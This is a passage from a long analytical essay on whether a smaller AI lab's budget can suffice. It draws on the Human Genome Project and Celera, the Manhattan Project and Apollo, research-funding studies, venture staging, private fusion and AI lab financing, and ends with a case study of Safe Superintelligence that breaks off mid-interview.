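The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and planned to finish in 2005. In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter announced a company, later named Celera, that would do the job in three years for $150 million to $300 million, Smaglik's *Privatizing the Human Genome?* reported at the time. On those figures, a challenger with a tenth of the money could finish first by using a different method.

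Both groups read DNA in short fragments and used computers to join the fragments that overlapped. The public project first divided the genome into pieces of about 170,000 letters at known positions, then broke up and reassembled each piece. Celera skipped that stage and broke up the whole genome at once. This was risky because about half of human DNA consists of repeated sequences, so a fragment may seem to fit in many places.

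The tenfold saving mostly disappears when similar work is compared. The $3 billion covered 13 years of work on many organisms, new technology, and ethics as well as human sequencing, which the Department of Energy's *Budget* calls "only a small fraction" of the total. NHGRI, the US agency that led the project, estimates in *The Cost of Sequencing a Human Genome* that the public draft cost about $300 million worldwide, roughly what Celera's backers committed. Celera also saved little by skipping the mapping and preparation of the pieces, which *On the sequencing of the human genome*, by Waterston, Lander and Sulston, puts at around a tenth of sequencing costs. Celera's speed owed a lot to buying 230 of the newest sequencing machines at once.

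Celera also had the public project's data. Under rules agreed in Bermuda in 1996, the public laboratories posted new sequences online within about a day. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the history of this policy. Celera's own reads covered each letter of the genome 5.1 times on average, about half the tenfold coverage Venter had originally projected. Venter told Congress that Celera's data alone covered 81% of the genome in January 2000 and that adding public data raised this to 90% (*Prepared Statement of J. Craig Venter, Ph.D*, 2000). He attributed the smaller number of reads to Celera's technique of reading both ends of each fragment.

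Scientists bitterly disputed how much the public data contributed to Celera's final result. Celera had cut the public sequences into evenly spaced, overlapping fragments and fed them into its software along with its own reads. Waterston and colleagues, who had led public laboratories, argued that these fragments preserved the public project's work, because evenly spaced fragments leave no gaps. When they tested this on one finished chromosome, half of the sequence reassembled from such fragments lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters, compared with 11,000 for random fragments with more than twice the coverage.

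Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that testing one clean chromosome was misleading. When they repeated the test on all the public data and allowed for errors, the figure fell to 6,800 letters. They said that Celera's 27 million paired reads had put the pieces in order. Half of Celera's sequence lay in ordered groups of pieces more than 3.56 million letters long, compared with under 0.27 million for the public draft.

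Both papers defend their authors' own projects, but they agree that Celera used the public data and that its 2001 paper presented no genome assembled from its own reads alone. Celera's method was sound, since it had already worked on the fruit fly, but its budget does not show what a human genome would have cost without the public data.

The lead didn't last. After Celera formed, the public project moved its planned finish up to 2003 and added an early draft, and both groups published in February 2001. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera had exclusive rights to 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, and lost those rights within two years as the public project sequenced the same genes.

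### Manhattan and Apollo

The Manhattan Project and Apollo had goals that did not need revising, and the basic physics of both was known before most of the money was spent. Their budgets sped up the work, largely by funding several approaches at once so that the failure of one would not stop the others.

*The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, breaks down the $1.89 billion that the Manhattan Project had spent by the end of 1945. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge took 63% and the plutonium works at Hanford 21%. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, took 4%. The project built two plants at Oak Ridge that separated uranium by different methods, because in 1942 nobody knew which would work. Each cost around half a billion dollars.

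Enrico Fermi's team demonstrated a nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, using a pile of graphite and uranium. Proving the principle took a tiny part of the Manhattan Project's budget, most of which went to producing enough material for a weapon. The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed an American design that spies had supplied, but the country still had to pay for reactors and plants to make the plutonium.

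Epoch AI's *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) notes that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of US economic output in their peak years, which would now be around $120 billion. It estimates that a national AI project on that scale could carry out a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, some 400 times the size of the Grok 4 run. The estimate can't show that a run of that size would achieve a particular goal, whereas the physicists of 1942 and the engineers of 1961 had good reason to believe that their plans would achieve theirs.

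Private labs are already spending on a similar scale. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is more than the entire Manhattan Project cost, even after increasing Stine's 2008 figure by half for inflation. A small lab that competes with labs spending this much, on a task the larger labs know how to do, is in a much worse position than Celera, whose budget roughly matched what the public laboratories spent on their draft.

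### Do larger budgets produce more per dollar?

Statistical studies can show how output usually varies with funding, which case histories can't. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) examined university researchers in three disciplines funded by a Canadian research council. They compared each researcher's funding with four measures over four years: articles published, total citations, citations to the most-cited article, and number of highly cited articles. Impact rose only weakly with funding, generally at a slowing rate, so large grants bought less impact per dollar. Researchers who also had money from a second federal council were no more productive than the rest.

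*Crowdfunding science* cites a study of US biomedical grants in which productivity levelled off above $700,000 a year per investigator. A review in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* finds that research groups seem to need about five to eight members, but finds no conclusive evidence of economies of scale beyond that.

These results favour a funding agency spreading a fixed sum among many researchers, but they are less encouraging for a small lab competing with a large one. If impact grew with the square root of funding, ten small grants would together produce about three times as much as one grant of the same total size, but each would produce only about a third as much as the large grant. The smallest lab in a field could therefore have the most impact per dollar and still the least in total.

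The studies also cover a narrow range of budgets. An AI lab that spends $10 million per researcher on compute is far outside the range in which biomedical productivity levelled off. The studies count papers and citations, which are poor measures of whether anyone built a working system. Grant committees favour people who have already published well, so the grants aren't random. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes, in setting out the case for concentrated funding, that some research needs an instrument too expensive for small grants.

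Team size is another way to measure scale. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work by how later ones cited it:

D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the work but none of its sources, b the number that cite both, and c the number that cite only its sources. A score near 1 means that the work displaced earlier work, and a score near −1 means that it extended earlier work. As teams grew from one member to 50, the average score for papers fell by 70 percentiles. The pattern also held between large and small teams that included the same person.

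Critics point out that the score changes with the length of reference lists and the growth of the literature. A more basic problem for judging a lab's budget is that a small team may have a large organisation behind it. Eight people wrote the Transformer paper, and most of them worked at Google. The study is a reason to expect original ideas from small groups, but it provides little evidence about groups with small budgets.

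*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which is estimated as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. The paper also found that research productivity declined for crop yields, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

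Critics question whether a constant percentage gain is a constant amount of progress, since each doubling of chip density adds twice as many transistors as the one before. Company accounts also make it hard to tell which spending went on which technology. But the finding that sustained progress has needed growing budgets held in every field studied. AI may be an extreme case. By Barnett's estimates, the compute used to develop a typical innovation nearly doubled each year, though he did not measure how much each innovation improved models. A budget that is sufficient today may not stay sufficient for long.

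### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

Compute is easier to divide than a collider, because half a fleet of chips can still do half the work, whereas a half-built Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) could do no physics. A lab can also rent chips for a month and then stop. If it owns more chips than it needs, it can rent them out, as xAI did with Colossus 1, but nobody wanted the 30 kilometres of tunnel dug for the SSC in Texas.

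Because compute is divisible, a lab can run larger and larger tests until the benefit is clear, instead of guessing the threshold in advance. If each run costs ten times as much as the one before, the earlier runs together add only about 11% to the cost of the last. The SSC's planners, by contrast, had to choose one energy and build for it. CERN came closer to the incremental approach, since it built each accelerator as an extension of the last, but its steps took decades.

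Climbing also changes what a threshold means for a small budget. Suppose an analyst thinks that a new method will need a run of between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP to prove itself, and considers each tenfold step within that range equally likely to contain the threshold. At $2 per H100-hour and 25% utilisation, the chances are:

| Largest run the lab can afford | Cost of that run | Chance of reaching the threshold |
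|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $22 million | one in three |
| 10^26 FLOP | $225 million | two in three |
| 10^27 FLOP | $2.2 billion | certain |

Any one idea needs a sharply defined minimum of compute, but a lab that doesn't know that minimum faces diminishing returns, like the grant holders in Fortin and Currie's study. The first $22 million adds as much to the lab's chance of success as the last $2 billion. A modest budget can therefore be a good bet even though it is more likely to fail than a large one.

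Compute spending can be divided only up to a point, because a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of connected chips at the same time, and a lab may be able to get them only by signing a multi-year contract. The largest sites, such as the $35 billion campus that Amazon built for Anthropic, are nearly as hard to repurpose as a collider, although other AI companies could use them.

Chips also lose value much faster than scientific instruments. CERN switched on the LHC in 2008, scheduled it to run until mid-2026, and plans at least another decade of work with an upgraded version. If AI chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, the same money buys 2.2 times as much compute after three years, so a lab has to keep spending on compute to keep up with its competitors. The improvement in chips also gives a lab some reason to delay large purchases, unless rental prices rise in the meantime,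 as they did in early 2026.

The collider and genome projects are better evidence of what it costs to reach a fixed result than of what it costs to stay ahead of competitors. The mass of the Higgs boson did not depend on who else was building colliders, and the human genome was the same length for Celera as for its rivals. An AI lab that wants to build the best model, however, has to surpass whatever its competitors build.

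### Applying the cases to the three standards

The colliders are most relevant to a lab that only wants to show that its idea works. A run slightly below the scale where the benefit appears may give only a hint of it, as the Tevatron did with the Higgs boson. But the lab can approach that scale in steps that each use little compute, so it needs a reserve for one or two steps beyond its best guess more than it needs a huge initial budget.

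A lab can use Flyvbjerg's records to estimate how large its reserve should be. The price of a known quantity of compute should be fairly predictable, like the cost of a solar farm, but the quantity a research programme will need is not. Screening 50 ideas and testing the best two at a tenth of frontier scale would take about $518 million of compute if everything went to plan. For information technology projects, the corrected forecast is a 54% overrun and the plain average is 73%. Overruns of that size would raise the total to between $800 million and $900 million. A lab with $1 billion could still pay that, but would have little left over. Information technology projects are only loosely comparable to AI research, so the true overrun could be well outside this range.

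Celera's budget looked sufficient in the genome race because another organisation had paid for data that Celera used. Before concluding from a follower's low spending that research is cheap, an analyst should add the cost of what the follower took from others. Celera could also rely on getting new data, since the public laboratories had promised to publish every day. AI labs have made no such promise to their competitors and are trying to stop distillation, so a follower may need a larger budget even if its plans don't change.

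Research has found that small teams produce more of the work that displaces earlier work, which is somewhat encouraging for a lab that wants to lead. Its prospects are best while nobody knows which method will work, because a richer rival then has no obvious place to spend its money. But a public success would show rivals where to spend, and they could then pay to move faster by trying several versions at once, as the Manhattan Project did. The public genome project revised its schedule in the same year that Celera formed.

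## What venture-funded research shows about staged money and runway

Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, at first pay for only enough work to show whether a larger payment is worth making. Many companies never get the second payment. Governments, by contrast, usually approve a collider or a Moon landing as a whole, even when they release the money year by year. Because venture capital comes in stages, a young AI lab rarely has the full cost of a frontier model in the bank. Its money has to last until its results are good enough for someone to pay for the next stage.

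### Paying for an experiment

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, explain staged funding with a small example. A project costs $110 to bring to market. It has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000 and a 99% chance of being worth nothing, so on average it loses money:

0.01 × $10,000 − $110 = −$10

No sensible investor would pay for it outright. But suppose a test exists that one project in ten passes. A project that passes has a 10% chance of success, and one that fails has none. After a pass, the project is worth:

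0.1 × $10,000 − $110 = $890

An investor who runs the test has a one-in-ten chance of reaching that point and can walk away otherwise, so the test is worth buying at any price below $89. The overall chance of success is still 1%, but the investor gains by saving the $110 in nine cases out of ten. Economists call the right to continue, without the obligation, a real option.

The option is worth less when the test reveals less. If half of all projects passed and each of those had a 2% chance of success, the test would be worth only $45. The test also has to cost little compared with the full project. Kerr and colleagues say that venture firms learned this by funding biofuel and solar companies, which had to build large plants before anyone knew whether their technology would be profitable. The firms then mostly stopped funding renewable energy production.

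AI research includes both kinds of project. An idea that shows its benefit at 0.1% of frontier scale suits staged funding, because one comparison costs about $2 million. If an idea looks useless below 10% of frontier scale, the first informative comparison costs about $225 million, which makes the project more like a solar plant. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that such costs can change the direction of innovation as well as its pace. A lab that needs each new funding round to keep operating has a reason to choose ideas that show early signs of success, even if a slower idea might be better.

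A lab also has to show its results to whoever pays for the next stage. Even a secretive lab that keeps its methods from rivals has to give new investors evidence they can check.

### How well investors choose

Kerr and colleagues examined US startups that first received early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% closed at a loss. The 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of all the returns. The researchers had to estimate many of the companies' final values, but the pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

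They also obtained records from one successful venture firm, which had invested more than $1 billion. Its partners had scored each company when they first invested, and the correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. Under the outside-view formula, a correlation of 0.1 means that a forecast should move only a tenth of the way from the class average towards the forecaster's own judgement. The firm had already turned down the companies it liked least, so its partners may be better judges than this figure suggests. Even so, an experienced investor's enthusiasm for a lab is weak evidence that the lab will succeed.

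### Drug development and the cost of failures

Drug companies also work in stages, and economists have better data on what their failures cost. In *Innovation in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2016), DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen collected costs for 106 drugs from ten companies. A drug goes through three phases of human trials, each larger than the last, and most drugs are dropped before completing all three.

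| Phase | Average cost of the phase | Share of drugs that reach it | Expected cost per drug that starts trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $25.3 million | 100% | $25.3 million |
| II | $58.6 million | 59.5% | $34.9 million |
| III | $255.4 million | 21.1% | $54.0 million |

Taking a drug through all three phases of clinical trials costs about $339 million. But a company spends an average of $114 million on each drug that starts trials, and only 11.8% of those drugs win approval, so it spends about $965 million on trials for every approval. Laboratory and animal work, including work on drugs that failed, raises the total to $1.4 billion. DiMasi and colleagues then add the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, which brings the total to $2.6 billion in 2013 prices.

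Critics object that the data are confidential and that the research centre behind the study takes money from the industry. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) used public filings instead and found a median cost of roughly $1 billion per successful drug. The two studies' totals differ by more than a factor of two, but both include the cost of failures and of waiting.

The same method applies to the 50-idea research programme, whose three steps would cost $57 million, $124 million and $337 million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the labs that try it find something worth taking to the second step, and 40% of those go on to the third. The average lab would spend about $186 million, and a lab that completed all three steps would spend $518 million. Investors as a group would spend about $930 million for each lab that reached the third step.

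An analyst asking whether one lab has enough money should use $518 million, plus a reserve. An investor who backs many labs, or a forecaster estimating how many will survive, should use $930 million.

### Private fusion beside ITER

In fusion research, we can directly compare a public project with a venture-funded one. ITER, in southern France, is an international project to build a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2018, and the company set out to build a much smaller tokamak called SPARC.

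| | ITER | SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| Money | more than €20 billion, estimated cost | nearly $3 billion, raised by August 2025 |
| Early target | first plasma in 2016 | net energy in 2025 |
| Later target | start of research in 2034 | net energy in 2027 |
| Magnetic field | 5.3 tesla | 12.2 tesla |

Net energy here means that the fusion reactions release more energy than the plasma absorbs from outside heating. If other conditions are equal, fusion power per cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's stronger field would therefore give it about 28 times ITER's power per cubic metre, so the company could plan a smaller and cheaper machine.

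The company's design depended on magnets made from a new type of superconductor, and it tested one before raising most of its money. It had raised a little over $200 million when it ran a full-scale magnet at 20 tesla in September 2021. Three months later, it announced a round of more than $1.8 billion. The early investors had in effect paid for the test, as in Kerr and colleagues' example. ITER's members, by contrast, had agreed in 2006 to build the whole machine.

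SPARC's budget does not yet prove that fusion is cheap. When the company building it had raised nearly $3 billion, neither SPARC nor ITER had run. The company also relied on decades of publicly funded tokamak experiments, much as Celera relied on public sequences. ITER costs more partly because it has aims that SPARC does not share, including giving each member's industry experience of building the parts.

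### What the survivors leave out

Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the best known of many private fusion companies. The 53 that the Fusion Industry Association surveyed in 2025 had raised almost $10 billion in total. General Fusion, an older company in Canada, laid off about a quarter of its staff that year for lack of money, even though its newest machine was running.

Survivor bias is the error of judging a group by the members that lasted. Google's first large round in 1999 was $25 million, and Kerr and colleagues report that one investor's half of it grew 320-fold. To learn how often $25 million is enough to build a dominant search engine, an analyst would also have to count the search companies that spent as much and disappeared. Similarly, if 20 small AI labs each spent $500 million and one succeeded, the field would have spent $10 billion per success, 20 times the successful lab's budget.

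Staged funding creates an error in the opposite direction. Investors give more money to companies whose early tests go well, so successful companies have larger budgets partly because they were already succeeding. A chart of total funding against results would overstate how much funding improves results. The fairest comparison is between labs that had raised similar sums at the same stage, before anyone knew which would succeed.

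### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges but received only about $130 million in donations. In 2017, it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, around a quarter of its expenses. OpenAI has said its leaders realised that year that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute.

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit's control. The company's first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's main reasons for the change were the cost of compute and the need to offer staff a financial stake. Four months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, which meant much of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. After a smaller investment in 2021, Microsoft committed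 a reported $10 billion more in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Each main funding stage was roughly eight to ten times as large as the one before. The donations were enough for the research that led to OpenAI's first GPT models, but OpenAI couldn't have paid for later models without changing what it offered funders. A lab's founding structure can therefore limit its compute as much as the amount of money it has.

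### Runway

Runway is how long a lab's money will last at its planned rate of spending. A lab with $5 billion that spends $1 billion a year has a runway of five years. If it tripled its spending every year, it would spend $1 billion in the first year and $3 billion in the second, then run out about six weeks into the third. It would need to start raising money before then, because negotiating a new round takes months and a lab that is almost out of money is in a weak position to bargain.

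A lab can stretch its runway by holding its spending flat, but it will then fall further behind the leaders. The analyst Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If the leader's spending triples yearly, a fixed budget that starts at 20% of the leader's will be about 7% of it after one year and 2% after two. Cheaper chips don't help the smaller lab hold its position, because the leader can buy them too.

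Suppose a lab wants to keep its R&D compute spending at 10% of a leader's, the tenfold gap that recurs in comparisons between labs. The leader starts by spending $8 billion a year, slightly less than the $9 billion OpenAI projected for 2025.

| Leader's yearly growth | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Three-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
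| Threefold | $0.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $7.2 billion | $10.4 billion |
| Fourfold | $0.8 billion | $3.2 billion | $12.8 billion | $16.8 billion |

With threefold annual growth, a lab that stays at a tenth of the leader's size for three years spends 13 times its first-year budget. An error in the growth rate matters more than most errors in estimating a lab's chips, since the total triples between the first row and the last.

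A lab that already had $10.4 billion could spend it evenly instead. Its budget would then be 43% of the leader's in the first year, 14% in the second and 5% in the third. Spending evenly suits a lab that expects to need its largest experiments early, but not one that wants to finish with a training run as large as everyone else's. It also uses up money before the lab knows whether its idea works.

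Raising the money in stages keeps the option to stop, but the lab may fail to close a later round. If it has a 70% chance of closing each of the two later rounds, it has only a 49% chance of holding its 10% share for all three years.

### Cloud companies and chip makers as funders

Venture firms alone could not support today's frontier budgets. US venture capital firms invested a total of $22 billion in 2,749 companies in 2010, according to Kerr and colleagues. The industry has grown since, but OpenAI expected to spend more than twice that sum on compute alone in 2026. Companies that sell compute have therefore become some of the largest funders of the labs that buy it.

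Cloud credits are the simplest form of this support. The cloud company gives the lab computing time instead of cash, sometimes in exchange for shares. An analyst should value credits at what the same compute would cost elsewhere. If the cloud company deducts $3 in credits per chip-hour and the market price is $2, then $100 million of credits is worth about $67 million. The lab can't use credits to pay its staff or to rent from a cheaper cloud company.

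Large suppliers also invest in stages. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google can therefore wait for proof that customers are paying, rather than just for a working product as a venture investor does.

Chip makers do something similar. NVIDIA has invested in SSI and has made what it calls a "significant investment" in Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati. Thinking Machines will deploy at least one gigawatt of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems, partly to train frontier models, and the two companies will design training and serving systems together.

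NVIDIA gains a customer and a share of any success, and the lab gains compute that it might not get otherwise. But the announcement doesn't give the size of the investment or the terms on which Thinking Machines will pay for the systems. An analyst should not add a gigawatt to the lab's fleet until the systems are running. Nor should an analyst treat the investment as independent evidence that the lab's research is good, because NVIDIA also profits from selling the chips.

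### Borrowing against future leases

A lab can also get compute that someone else has bought with borrowed money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) describes a large example. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt to the plan.

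The larger part pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. If the payments stop, the lenders can claim the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the systems, has promised to cover part of the loss. The lenders fall into three groups.

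| Group | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

Group B charges 2.75 percentage points more than A2, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's promise to the A2 lenders is worth at most that much, because those lenders are also repaid before group B.

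The lenders release the money in about 16 steps as the chips arrive. Unlike venture rounds, these steps depend on equipment deliveries rather than on Anthropic's research results.

The other $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. A company called Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner in New York State, lenders still charge 7.75% interest. Epoch AI thinks that rate reflects the risk of construction delays and the limits of Google's support.

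At these prices, a gigawatt of chips and buildings costs up to about $45 billion. In 2025, Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in its first round, so it is very unlikely to buy a gigawatt with its investors' cash. It would need a lease, a loan or a supplier willing to wait for payment.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The evidence supports this for Anthropic, and probably for OpenAI, but it is much less informative about a lab with no revenue. Anthropic already had billions of dollars in sales when lenders agreed to these terms, and it still needed two of the world's richest technology companies to back most of the debt. Lenders would have little reason to trust a five-year lease from a lab with no customers unless a supplier guaranteed nearly all of it.

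Borrowing also removes the flexibility that makes staged funding attractive. A venture investor can stop after a bad result, but a lab that has signed a five-year lease must keep paying. Some suppliers add interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash. Rijo describes $42 billion of Broadcom notes that cover Anthropic's chip rent on this basis at 9% interest, so a dollar left unpaid for five years becomes a debt of $1.54.

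Selling shares to the public avoids fixed repayments. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Few labs can do the same, because public investors expect audited accounts and usually an operating business. Listing also requires a lab to publish much of what it might prefer to keep secret.

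### What Anthropic has committed to pay

Anthropic's filings show how large a leading lab's commitments have become, although news reports of the total differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. The lowest figure, about $145 billion in InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*, covers only three deals and includes no amount for the one with Google and Broadcom, whose value was undisclosed. Suppliers' accounts did not provide the missing figures because, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, they included the two largest deals, with Google and Amazon, only within much larger totals.

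Reports on the October filing then gave several figures, most of which are subtotals of one list. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) reported at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) counted $630 billion across seven contracts. Downing and Mowshowitz both put the total at roughly $800 billion.

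| Contracts | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX | $390 billion | $390 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | up to $86 billion | $476 billion |
| Chip leases | $125 billion to $160 billion | $601 billion to $636 billion |
| More Google capacity for 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion | $726 billion to $786 billion |

The first row is Kahn's figure for the four largest cloud suppliers. The amount for Nscale and Lambda comes from the breakdown of a draft filing in Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which also lists more than $160 billion for Broadcom's chips. Forlini gives $125.2 billion for five-year leases, excluding interest. The two lease figures may describe largely the same contracts. Kahn's $475 billion covers the first two rows, Tully's $630 billion covers the first three, and the totals of $750 billion and $800 billion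 cover the first four.

Forlini's own total of $542 billion to $567 billion is harder to reconcile. It starts from $417 billion of contracts that she says Anthropic signed on December 31, 2025. That date can't be right for all of them, because *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) dates the Google contract to March 2026 and the Amazon contract to April. The total also seems to leave out most of the chip leases.

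The first filing left the total blank, but an amendment on November 2 gave it as $895.4 billion. Rijo notes that this includes deals signed after September 30. The contracts in the first three rows account for only about $610 billion to $640 billion of it, even after a small increase in Google's share. The rest must come from commitments that these reports don't itemise. A further amendment on November 10 put the total at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The extra Google capacity in the last row is not in the table of obligations, according to Sean, so including it would bring the total to just over $1 trillion.

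Whether Anthropic can pay depends more on when its payments are due than on their total. It owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale added $81.3 billion before fees. Together, these would cover the first year's payments three times, without counting any revenue.

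Anthropic's later payments depend on revenue growth. Its commitments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, while its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Kahn reports that customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future revenue as of June, and that many can cut their use or leave at short notice. Tully found that 70% of the $630 billion in commitments was non-cancellable, so Anthropic can't easily get out of them.

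Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it keeps to that, the commitments are a conservative estimate of the compute it will have. They also suggest that spending growth may slow. The $70.7 billion is about 1.8 times annualized compute spending in the third quarter, well short of fourfold, though new contracts would add to it. A smaller lab trying to hold its share would benefit from any slowdown.

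### Falling AI shares and the next round

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value in October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). The fall could make later funding rounds smaller, more expensive or impossible, and the effect will differ between labs.

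A lower valuation is the mildest of these problems. Suppose a lab needs to raise $7.2 billion, the third-year figure in the threefold case, and investors value it at $36 billion including the new money. It has to sell 20% of itself, or 27% if the valuation falls by a quarter. Its founders and earlier investors would dislike selling the larger share, but the lab would still get its compute.

The greater danger is that nobody offers the money at all, which Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf call financing risk in *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017). A venture with good results can still run out of money because investors have become cautious. Its backers can protect it by paying more up front, but they then lose part of the option to stop funding it. The paper predicts that investors will respond by choosing less innovative ventures, which would hurt a lab with an unusual method more than one that copies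 the leaders.

The worst precedent is the end of the dot-com boom. Between 2000 and 2002, venture investment in US companies fell by about four-fifths and the Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters. Promising companies closed along with hopeless ones. The Next Web reported that in early November 2026 the Nasdaq was about 12% below its October record (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026), so the dot-com collapse shows what could happen if the decline continued for much longer.

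So far, the strongest labs have kept raising money. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, while US share indexes were at seven-month lows. That implies an offer price of about $83, above Anthropic's proposed range of $70 to $78. DeepSeek's round of nearly $16 billion also came in October. But Anthropic generated cash from its business in the first half of 2026, and DeepSeek had released several leading open models. When prices fall, investors have less reason to back a lab that has neither revenue nor a model.

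Supplier money may not be a reliable fallback either. The chip makers that invest in labs are among the companies whose shares fell, and they have less reason to fund new customers if they expect demand to weaken. A lab with two sources of money, each with a 30% chance of failing, would lose both only 9% of the time if the sources were independent, but as much as 30% of the time if one market decline could stop both.

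## A worked case: Safe Superintelligence

SSI has no revenue and has not released a model, and its largest reported investment comes from a chip maker. SSI publishes no accounts, so outsiders have to judge its budget from funding reports, a few short announcements and an interview in which Ilya Sutskever defended it.

### Money, staff and chips

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 and $2 billion in April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. NVIDIA invested in July 2026, but neither company disclosed the amount. FutureSearch (2026) cites a Reuters report of a planned $5 billion investment, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg's "multiple billions of dollars". The three rounds total about $8 billion if NVIDIA invests the full $5 billion.

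Several reports give $7 billion instead. SiliconANGLE attributes that figure to PitchBook, a database of private funding. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, says SSI raised the $7 billion before the NVIDIA deal, which would make the total about $12 billion. That is unlikely because Sutskever put the total at $3 billion in November 2025, so SSI would have had to raise another $4 billion in eight months without announcing it. PitchBook may have added NVIDIA's $5 billion to the $2 billion round and left out the first round. The best-supported totals are $3 billion before the deal and about $8 billion after it.

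FutureSearch estimates that SSI has about 50 staff, though only 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn in July 2026. Co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI. Sutskever then became chief executive and Daniel Levy became president.

Google Cloud became SSI's main supplier of compute in April 2025, providing Google's TPU chips. Neither company said how many.

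### The exchange between Sutskever and Patel

In a November 2025 interview, published in transcript as *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked whether a new era of research would still need tremendous amounts of compute. Sutskever replied that research can be limited by a lack of ideas or a lack of means to test them. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to produce convincing demonstrations. He said computers are now so large that it is "not obvious" a lab needs much more compute to prove an idea, and cited AlexNet and the Transformer, which used few chips. He conceded that more compute helps a lab build the best system, especially when every lab works within the same paradigm.

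Patel objected that the Transformer had to be validated at larger scale, and asked how SSI could tell which of 50 ideas were "brittle" without the compute that other frontier labs have.

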